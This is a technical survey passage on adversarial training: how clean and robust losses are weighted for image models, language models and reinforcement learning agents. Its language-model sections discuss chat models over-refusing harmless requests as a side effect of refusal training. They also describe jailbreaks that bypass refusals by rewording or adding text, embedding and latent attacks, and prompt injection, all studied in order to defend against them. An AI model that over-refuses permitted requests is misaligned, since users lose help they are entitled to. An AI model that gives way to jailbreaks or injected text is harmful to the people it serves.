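The gradients of the clean loss and the attacked loss conflict when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, which makes their dot product negative. Then a small step in the direction that lowers one loss fastest raises the other.

For example, a model with two parameters might have a clean loss with gradient g_c = (2, 0) and an attacked loss with gradient g_a = (−1, 2), whose dot product is −2. Training on the clean loss plus β times the attacked loss moves the parameters against g_c + β · g_a. The table shows the resulting changes for a small step, per unit of learning rate.

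| β | Combined gradient | Change in clean loss | Change in attacked loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (1.8, 0.4) | −3.6 | +1 |
| 1 | (1, 2) | −2 | −3 |
| 3 | (−1, 6) | +2 | −13 |

Both losses fall when β is between 0.4 and 2. This range changes with every batch, so a constant β can be inside it on one batch and outside it on the next.

However, conflict between the gradients does not prove that the weight is wrong. Training at a fixed β converges where the combined gradient is zero, so g_c = −β · g_a. Unless both gradients are zero, they point in exactly opposite directions there, even if the model is on the Pareto front. Avoiding conflict can change training's path and where it stops, but it does not by itself produce a better front.

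Conflict-aware adversarial training, introduced by Xue and colleagues in 2024, measures the angle between the clean and attacked gradients. If the angle is too wide, the method adds enough of the clean gradient to the attacked gradient to raise its cosine with the clean gradient to a set target. In the example, a target of 0 means adding half of g_c. The update direction becomes (0, 2), which leaves the clean loss unchanged to first order and is equivalent to β = 2. A target of 0.8 is equivalent to β ≈ 0.55. The method therefore sets a new β for every batch and needs a separate gradient for each loss. Xue and colleagues argue that it gives a better trade-off than a fixed weighted average. But it gives the clean loss more weight whenever the gradients conflict, so a lower constant β might have a similar effect.

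Waseda and colleagues study a different conflict, between classification and a penalty that makes the network's internal features similar on clean and attacked inputs. Suppose a useful feature has the value 2 on the clean image and 0.5 on the attacked one. Penalizing the squared difference pulls the clean value down as strongly as it pulls the attacked value up, and lowering the clean value can hurt classification. Their method blocks the penalty's gradient through the clean branch, so the penalty directly pulls only the attacked value. Virtual adversarial training also treats the clean prediction as a constant. Blocking the gradient adds almost no computation, but both values depend on the same parameters, so an update that raises the attacked value can still change the clean one.

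### ExGrad and negative clean weights

In *ExGrad*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) choose the weights by testing the effect of each gradient. For every batch, they compute the gradients of the clean loss, the attacked loss and the AWP loss. They take a small trial step along each gradient from the same starting parameters and measure how much the correct class's lead changes on the attacked images. They then solve a small optimisation problem to find the three coefficients predicted to improve those leads most. The coefficients must add up to 1 and the length of their vector is capped, but individual coefficients may be negative.

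The clean coefficient soon became negative in almost every batch. In the difference form of the penalty, this coefficient is 1 − β, so a negative value means β is above 1. At a limit of 1.0, the average clean coefficient at the best checkpoints was −0.326, or β ≈ 1.33. Wu and colleagues' best weights in this form were also above 1. The complete update still usually lowered the clean loss, because the other two gradients point partly in the same direction as the clean gradient.

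The table shows CIFAR-10 results for a 28-layer network of width 4, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.21% | 52.33% | 49.53% |
| TRADES, β = 9 | 82.40% | 53.12% | 49.88% |
| AWP | 82.62% | 56.48% | 51.07% |
| ExGrad, limit 0.8 | 83.75% | 56.51% | 51.25% |
| ExGrad, limit 1.0 | 81.19% | 58.95% | 50.71% |
| ExGrad, limit 1.2 | 79.77% | 59.23% | 49.96% |

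Raising the limit from 0.8 to 1.2 increased accuracy under PGD by 2.72 points but lowered both clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. A developer who relied on PGD to choose the limit would therefore subtract too much of the clean gradient. Wu and colleagues also used PGD to measure their gains from weights above 1, so those gains may not hold under AutoAttack either.

At a limit of 0.8, ExGrad's clean accuracy was 1.13 points higher than AWP's, with about the same accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, ExGrad was ahead by 3.84 points on clean accuracy and 1.75 under AutoAttack, which is the best evidence that the method can improve the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. The results were less clear with a larger network on CIFAR-10, where ExGrad gained 0.47 points under AutoAttack but lost 0.83 points of clean accuracy. Ye and colleagues also chose every method's checkpoints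 by PGD accuracy on the test set, and did not try a range of settings for AWP.

ExGrad adjusts its three coefficients for each batch, but most of its gain in PGD accuracy over AWP came from their average values. With the coefficients fixed at their averages from the best checkpoints at a limit of 1.0, clean accuracy was 80.85% and accuracy under PGD was 58.35%, compared with 81.19% and 58.95% when the coefficients varied. A developer could use these averages without the trial steps. An epoch of ExGrad takes 1.45 times as long as one of AWP and 1.72 times as long as one of plain adversarial training.

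### One network for many weights

Once-for-all adversarial training, a method from 2020, lets the developer change β at test time without retraining. It uses the difference form of the penalty and gives the network β as an extra input. During training, the method draws β at random from a set such as 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1, and small added layers rescale the network's internal features according to the value.

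Clean and attacked images produce features with different averages and spreads, which causes problems for normalisation layers. The method therefore keeps separate normalisation statistics for β = 0 and for larger weights. A network trained with one shared set and without β = 0 came within about half a point of separately trained CIFAR-10 models. Its highest clean accuracy was 91.5%, compared with 93.1% with two sets.

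If a single model with an adjustable weight matches separately trained models, it offers the same trade-offs they do. This is still useful, because a developer can train once, measure the whole trade-off on validation images, and then choose a weight for each application.

### Training separate learners and merging them

*Generalist++* gives each objective its own copy of the network. In the version for clean and robust accuracy, Wang and colleagues train one learner on clean images and another on attacked ones, each with its own learning rate and optimiser. After every step, a global learner's parameters move slightly towards a mixture of the two:

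θ_global ← 0.999 · θ_global + 0.001 · [γ · θ_robust + (1 − γ) · θ_clean].

Once both learners are reasonably well trained, the method periodically resets them to the global parameters. This keeps their parameters close together, because averaging two good networks that are far apart can produce a bad one. For example, a network that computes u · v · x returns x when u = v = 1 and also when u = v = −1, but averaging those parameters gives u = v = 0, so the averaged network always returns zero.

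The mixing ratio γ is still a weight. If the learners start from the same parameters, take one plain gradient step at the same learning rate and are then averaged directly, the result is the same as one step on γ times the attacked loss plus (1 − γ) times the clean loss. Any advantage over a fixed weight must therefore come from training the learners apart for longer, from their separate settings, or from the running average, which other methods can also use.

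Wang and colleagues report better trade-offs than existing methods and prove that merging lowers the expected error if the individual learners are well trained. Showing that separate training itself improves the trade-off would require a comparison with a sweep of β that uses the same running average. The clean learner adds only one forward and backward pass per batch to the eleven or so that adversarial training with a ten-step attack already takes. Memory has to hold three sets of parameters during training, but only the global learner is needed afterwards.

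### Mixing two models at test time

A developer who already has an accurate model and a robust one can combine them without further training, most simply by choosing one at random for each input. If the attacker has to commit to an input before the choice, the expected clean accuracy is the average of the two models' clean accuracies, and the expected robust accuracy is at least the average of their robust accuracies. In the 2019 TRADES sweep, the models at β = 0.1 and β = 5 average 86.5% clean and 38.6% robust accuracy. The single model at β = 1 had 87.01% and 44.68%, so choosing at random between two models may give a much worse trade-off than training one model at an intermediate β.

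Averaging the models' probabilities can do better because it takes account of their confidence. Let the robust model have a share α of the average and the accurate model the rest. Even if an attack makes the accurate model completely certain of a wrong class, the mixture stays correct as long as the robust model's probability for the correct class leads every other class by more than

(1 − α)/α.

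At α = 0.75, the required lead is one third. The accurate model can still correct the robust model's errors on clean images. For example, if the robust model gives the correct class 0.30 and a wrong class 0.45, and the accurate model gives them 0.95 and 0.03, the mixture gives them 0.46 and 0.35, so it classifies the image correctly.

Averaging the two models' outputs can improve the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy if the robust model has low confidence when it misclassifies clean images and high confidence when it resists attacks. If it is equally confident in both cases, changing the mixing weight α mostly trades one accuracy for the other. The developer can adjust α at any time, but every prediction requires running both networks. Robustness tests have to attack the mixture as a whole, including with gradient-free attacks, because the accurate model can cause gradient masking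 when it is very confident.

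## How do these choices change in language models and reinforcement learning?

Image attacks make small changes to pixel values, but a language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attacker can only swap, add or delete whole tokens. Finding the worst change means trying many candidates, which is usually too slow to repeat at every training step.

Most methods therefore attack the model's embeddings instead of its input tokens. An embedding is the vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that the first layer produces for each token, and PGD can shift those numbers as it shifts pixels. Latent methods do the same to the hidden activations deeper in the network.

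A shifted embedding usually matches no token, so nobody can judge whether a shift of size 0.05 changes a sentence's meaning. The effect of a given radius also depends on the scale of the embeddings. In a simple network, doubling all the embeddings and halving the weights applied to them leaves every output the same, but it halves the relative change that a fixed radius allows. If training can alter the embeddings, a model can lower the penalty by enlarging them, without becoming any more robust to changed words.

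*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) sets the radius relative to the average size of each model's embeddings, but the values used still ranged from 0.05 to 0.1 across five models. Developers also have to tune the radius together with β, since changing either changes the strength of the penalty.

### Smoothness penalties in fine-tuning

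Developers often fine-tune a pre-trained language model on a small labelled dataset, which it can easily overfit. Miyato and colleagues had already applied virtual adversarial training to text classification with few labels. *SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) applied a similar penalty to the fine-tuning of pre-trained models. The penalty is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the predictions at the clean and attacked embeddings. They used one attack step, a radius of 0.00001 in the maximum norm, and a β of 1, 3 or 5.

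SMART also has a proximal term, which penalizes updates that move the model's predictions far from those made with a running average of its earlier parameters. The table shows accuracy on development data for BERT-base, a language model with 110 million parameters. RTE, QNLI and MNLI test inference between pieces of text, and SST-2 tests whether a model can tell if a film review is positive.

| Task | Training examples | Ordinary | Smoothness penalty only | Proximal term only | Both |
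|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 63.5% | 71.2% | 70.8% | 71.2% |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 92.8% | 93.0% |
| QNLI | 108,000 | 91.1% | 91.6% | 91.3% | 91.7% |
| MNLI | 393,000 | 84.5% | 85.4% | 84.8% | 85.6% |

The smoothness penalty raised accuracy on RTE by 7.7 points, but the proximal term alone raised it by 7.3. RTE has only 277 development examples, so the difference is a single example. Most of the gain on RTE may come from restraining fine-tuning in any way. On MNLI, however, the smoothness penalty added 0.9 points and the proximal term only 0.3.

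The development results also seem to overstate SMART's benefit. With RoBERTa, a larger model, SMART raised RTE accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0% on development data, but scored 87.9% on the hidden test set. An ensemble of ordinary RoBERTa models had scored 88.2% on that test set.

The penalty can raise clean accuracy by reducing overfitting, much as adversarial training helped Tsipras and colleagues' image models when examples were scarce. In another of Jiang and colleagues' experiments, adding SMART to a model trained on several tasks raised its accuracy on an inference task by 0.6 points with 549 examples of that task and by 0.1 points with all 549,367.

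The radius is also tiny. A 20-token sentence has about 15,000 embedding values in BERT-base, and shifting each by 0.00001 moves the sentence a Euclidean distance of about 0.001. A perturbation that small is unlikely to turn one word into another, so it creates little conflict with the correct label. It may also do little to protect the model against changed words.

In *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this protection directly by training BERT-base with several methods and attacking it with TextFooler, which replaces words with close substitutes. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack.

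| Dataset | Ordinary | SMART | TRADES | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.32% / 8.14% | 91.78% / 10.45% | 87.19% / 9.46% | 89.11% / 12.96% |
| QNLI | 90.60% / 8.80% | 91.77% / 8.50% | 86.22% / 9.45% | 87.00% / 11.30% |
| IMDB | 91.21% / 24.48% | 91.90% / 24.50% | 88.34% / 25.50% | 90.43% / 26.31% |
| AG News | 91.90% / 20.50% | 92.20% / 22.45% | 89.42% / 33.90% | 90.82% / 37.20% |

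SMART raised clean accuracy on three of the four datasets but never added more than 2.3 points of robust accuracy. TRADES and PGD training lowered clean accuracy on all four. They raised robust accuracy by 13 and 17 points on AG News but by much less on the other datasets, so resistance to shifted embeddings carries over unevenly to changed words.

When Zhu and colleagues increased the step size of PGD training on SST-2, clean accuracy fell and robust accuracy rose, until training failed to converge. So the usual trade-off returns once the perturbations are large enough to matter. The gains in clean accuracy at small radii are better understood as an effect of regularisation than as evidence that models can become robust without losing clean accuracy.

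One method gives each attack step a learned weight. Adding it to PGD training raised accuracy under TextFooler by 3.10 points on SST-2 and 5.50 on QNLI, and changed clean accuracy by less than a point. On IMDB and AG News, the gains were 0.81 and 1.50 points. Its β was set by a formula based on the number of attack steps, and other values were left for future work.

### Refusals and usefulness in chat models

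Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but users can often get around this by rewording a request or adding text to it. An earlier defence, R2D2, searched for such additions during training, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of model evaluations per attack. Xhonneux and colleagues replaced that search with ten PGD steps on the embeddings, which made training 299 times cheaper. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), minimises

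α · [ −log p(refusal | x + δ) + log p(harmful answer | x + δ) ] − log p(good answer | u).

Here x is a harmful request, u is an ordinary one, and δ is the perturbation, within the radius, that makes the harmful answer most probable. The last term keeps the model useful, so it corresponds to the standard loss, and the coefficient α corresponds to β.

In image training, the standard loss and the penalty apply to the same picture, but here they apply to different requests. A model that refused everything would do well on the bracketed terms and badly only on the ordinary requests in the training data. If none of those ordinary requests resemble harmful ones, the model can learn to refuse harmless questions that are worded like harmful ones. The earlier R2D2 method needed a usefulness term to prevent blanket refusals.

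The bracketed term, like the attacked loss on an image, measures more than sensitivity. It pushes the model to refuse x even when δ = 0, so raising α strengthens refusal in general as well as making it more robust.

Nothing limits how far training can lower the second term in the bracket, because the harmful answer can always become less probable. Xhonneux and colleagues added cut-offs to both terms so that training stops pushing once a term is low enough. (Their printed formula reduces the gradient above the cut-off instead of below it, which would have the opposite effect.)

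They also proposed CAPO, which needs no ordinary requests. Let h be how much the log-odds of the refusal over the harmful answer have risen, comparing the trained model under attack with the original model without one. CAPO minimises

( h − 1/(2b) )².

At b = 0.25, the target for h is 2, so training aims to multiply the odds of refusing by about 7.4. The loss rises if h goes past the target, which keeps the model closer to the original. The paper calls this coefficient β. A larger value sets a smaller target change, the reverse of how a penalty weight works.

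One test for needless refusals used 40 harmless requests written in the same grammatical style as the harmful training requests. R2D2 often refused them, while CAT and CAPO models refused substantially fewer. Earlier evaluations had missed the problem because they used the chat format in safety tests but not in tests of usefulness.

### Perturbing hidden activations

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, perturbed the activations at four layers evenly spaced through the network. They limited the size of the perturbation separately at each layer and chose the radius of that limit by a sweep. They perturbed only the token positions in the request, because the attack and the training step have different target answers.

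To preserve usefulness, they alternated the robust training of Llama 2 with ordinary fine-tuning on harmless conversations. For Llama 3, they instead penalised the KL divergence between the original and new models' predictions on such conversations, which generally worked better. This penalty uses the original model's behaviour as the standard instead of the correct answer.

The table gives the Llama 3 results, with attack success averaged over six kinds of attack. MMLU tests general knowledge, and compliance is the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse. The last row shows the results of combining refusal training with attacks on both embeddings and activations.

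| Training | MMLU | Compliance | Average attack success | Highest attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.8% | 100% | 19.6% | 48.8% |
| Refusal training | 63.9% | 100% | 6.0% | 14.3% |
| With embedding and latent attacks | 61.3% | 99.8% | 1.8% | 6.8% |

Ordinary refusal training removed most of the successful attacks without measurably reducing performance. The perturbations removed most of the rest but lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points. Compliance hardly changed. On Llama 2, it fell from 97.6% to 96.2%, compared with 93.8% for R2D2, but the standard errors were about two points, so the two methods may not differ on this measure. Sheshadri and colleagues also counted refusals by searching for standard phrases, which would miss a vague or unhelpful answer.

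### What the same settings cost other models

More recent results show larger and less predictable losses. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, trained six chat models with CAT, all with α = 0.5 and a radius of 0.05. They measured usefulness as the share of comparisons in which a judge model preferred the chat model's answer to an older reference model's. Each cell gives this win rate, then the average success rate of six attacks.

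| Model | Original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 76.9% / 60.1% | 36.7% / 7.6% | 65.1% / 10.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0% / 59.8% | 15.8% / 4.9% | 29.1% / 5.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.7% / 21.2% | 67.5% / 12.4% | 65.8% / 5.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0% / 20.5% | 45.7% / 2.1% | 29.7% / 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1% / 53.8% | 77.1% / 12.5% | 74.1% / 9.0% |
| Gemma-2B | 64.0% / 21.7% | 41.8% / 6.1% | 40.4% / 6.3% |

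CAT lowered the win rate by 14 points on Qwen2.5 and by 75 on Mistral. A weight and radius that work for one model can therefore badly degrade another. These losses seem to conflict with Xhonneux and colleagues' report that CAT maintains usefulness, but their tests relied partly on multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer well even if its written answers have become poor.

ER-CAT adds a penalty on the embedding matrix, based on a theorem about a simplified linear model. The theorem limits the model's error under attack by an expression that grows with

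( sum of σ⁴ ) / ( smallest σ⁴ + ε⁴ ),

where the σ are the singular values of the matrix, the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions. With singular values of 1 and 0.1 and a radius of 0.05, the ratio is about 9,400. With both at 0.55 it is 2. The new penalty is therefore the spread of the singular values around their average.

Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT gives a better trade-off than CAT, but they also lowered α from 0.5 to 0.1 for ER-CAT, which weakens the refusal term. That change alone would raise Vicuna's win rate and slightly raise its attack success, as they observed. Llama-2 did gain robustness with almost no loss of usefulness, but Llama-3.1 did worse on both measures with ER-CAT than with CAT. A fairer test would run both methods at several values of α.

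As the weight of the embedding penalty varied from 0.2 to 1, Vicuna's win rate moved between 57% and 70% with no clear trend. Fu and Wang suspect that AdamW, a version of Adam, cancels the weight by normalising the gradient. However, the weight multiplies only one term of the loss, so this explanation works if the embedding penalty dominates the gradient of the embedding parameters. If the penalty's gradient is negligible, changing the weight would have little effect because the penalty would barely contribute to the update.

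Emphasizing harder examples during training may help. The WARDEN method in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) gives more weight to the attacked requests with the highest loss, but limits how far the weights can depart from equal. The paper reports substantially fewer successful attacks, with computation and loss of usefulness similar to those of CAT and CAPO.

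Training with embedding perturbations may not help at all against some threats. *SecPO* (2026) studies prompt injection, in which text inside a document tries to redirect the model processing it. The comparison used Llama-3.1-8B and DPO, a method that trains a model to prefer one answer over another. Attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time when training used fixed text examples, and between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time across six configurations that used embedding perturbations.

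In one of these set-ups, raising the number of attack steps from five to ten lowered attack success from 3.3% to 2.2%, but accuracy fell from 45.2% to 25.9% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and from 83.0% to 69.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Adding attack steps can evidently make training too strong even if the loss coefficients stay fixed.

### Smooth policies in reinforcement learning

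In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, acts, and receives a reward. Its policy gives a probability for each action in each state. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020; not the TRADES group) considers an attacker who changes what the agent observes but not the true state. For example, a car might receive a wrong position from its sensors and steer into a wall.

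They prove that the attacker can lower the agent's expected total reward by at most

C · (largest total variation distance between the policy at s and at ŝ),

where ŝ is any observation within the radius of the true state s. Total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability that two policies give to any set of actions. With γ as the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less,

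C = 2 · [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] · (largest possible reward per step).

At γ = 0.99, C is about 19,800 times the largest reward. The discounted total reward is always between −100 and 100 times the largest reward, so it can fall by at most 200 times that reward. The bound is therefore useful only if an attack changes the action probabilities by less than about 1%. It supports penalising changes in the policy but doesn't show how strong the penalty should be.

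Total variation is hard to compute for most policies, so Zhang and colleagues penalise the KL divergence, which limits it. For PPO, a common training algorithm, the policy draws an action from a normal distribution around a mean μ. With one action value and a standard deviation of σ, the penalty is the largest value of

( μ(ŝ) − μ(s) )² / (2σ²)

within the radius. If an attack moves the mean by 0.1, the penalty is 0.125 at σ = 0.2 and 0.5 at σ = 0.1. As the agent explores less and σ shrinks, the penalty gets stronger even though its weight stays the same.

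As in TRADES, the search for ŝ needs random noise to start. Another version uses more compute to calculate an upper bound on the penalty instead, which can also certify how far an action may move. The rest of the objective is the algorithm's usual policy loss, which serves as the standard loss.

The table compares agents trained without the penalty to agents trained with its search version. PPO and DDPG control simulated robots, while DQN plays Atari games. Each cell gives the ordinary reward, then the reward under the strongest attack tried.

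| Task | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 3,168 / 734 | 3,523 / 1,403 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 4,620 / 914 | 4,912 / 2,468 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 5,271 / 884 | 6,624 / 6,074 |
| Hopper, DDPG | 3,302 / 606 | 3,068 / 1,609 |
| Ant, DDPG | 1,487 / 142 | 2,186 / 2,007 |
| Freeway, DQN | 34.0 / 0.0 | 33.9 / 23.7 |
| BankHeist, DQN | 1,308 / 56 | 1,245 / 1,006 |

Reward under attack rose in every task, and ordinary reward fell by 7% at most. On Humanoid, ordinary reward rose by 26%, and Zhang and colleagues confirmed the improvement with at least 15 training runs of each method. They had also retuned ordinary PPO for this task, so a poor baseline doesn't explain the improvement. They suggest that the penalty helps where the observation has many values (376 for Humanoid) and training is difficult.

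In reinforcement learning, as in image classification, testing with weak attacks overstates robustness. On Humanoid, an ordinary PPO agent still earned a reward of 5,495 under an attack guided by its own estimates of future reward, but only 884 under the strongest attack.

Adversarial training did badly by comparison. When PPO agents faced attacks on half of their training steps, their ordinary reward dropped to 174 on Hopper and 234 on Humanoid. This is probably because an agent's actions determine which states it sees next, so if attacks keep making it fall, it gets little experience of walking. The penalty avoids this problem because the agent acts on true observations and the attack appears only in the loss.

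The penalty weight had no common scale across algorithms. Zhang and colleagues searched from 0.003 to 1 for PPO, from 0.005 to 0.02 for DQN, and from 30 to 1,000 for most DDPG tasks. DDPG needs a large weight because it balances the penalty against an estimate of total future reward, which can run into the hundreds. They note that a larger weight gives PPO tighter certificates but lowers its performance. The table lists rewards for selected weights, so it shows that the penalty can help but not how quickly reward falls when the weight is too large.

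They also introduced the penalty gradually. The radius rose from zero over the first three quarters of PPO training, and DDPG trained without the penalty for the first half of its steps.

A smoothness penalty penalizes changes in the agent's action without accounting for their consequences, even though some don't reduce its reward and others end the episode. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) addresses this by alternating between training an attacker to lower the agent's total reward and training the agent against that attacker. It also allows policies that use past observations, because the 2020 work had shown that a policy based only on the current observation may not be best in every state.

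For tasks with a fixed set of actions, *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) instead builds the limit into the network by using policies with a bounded Lipschitz constant.
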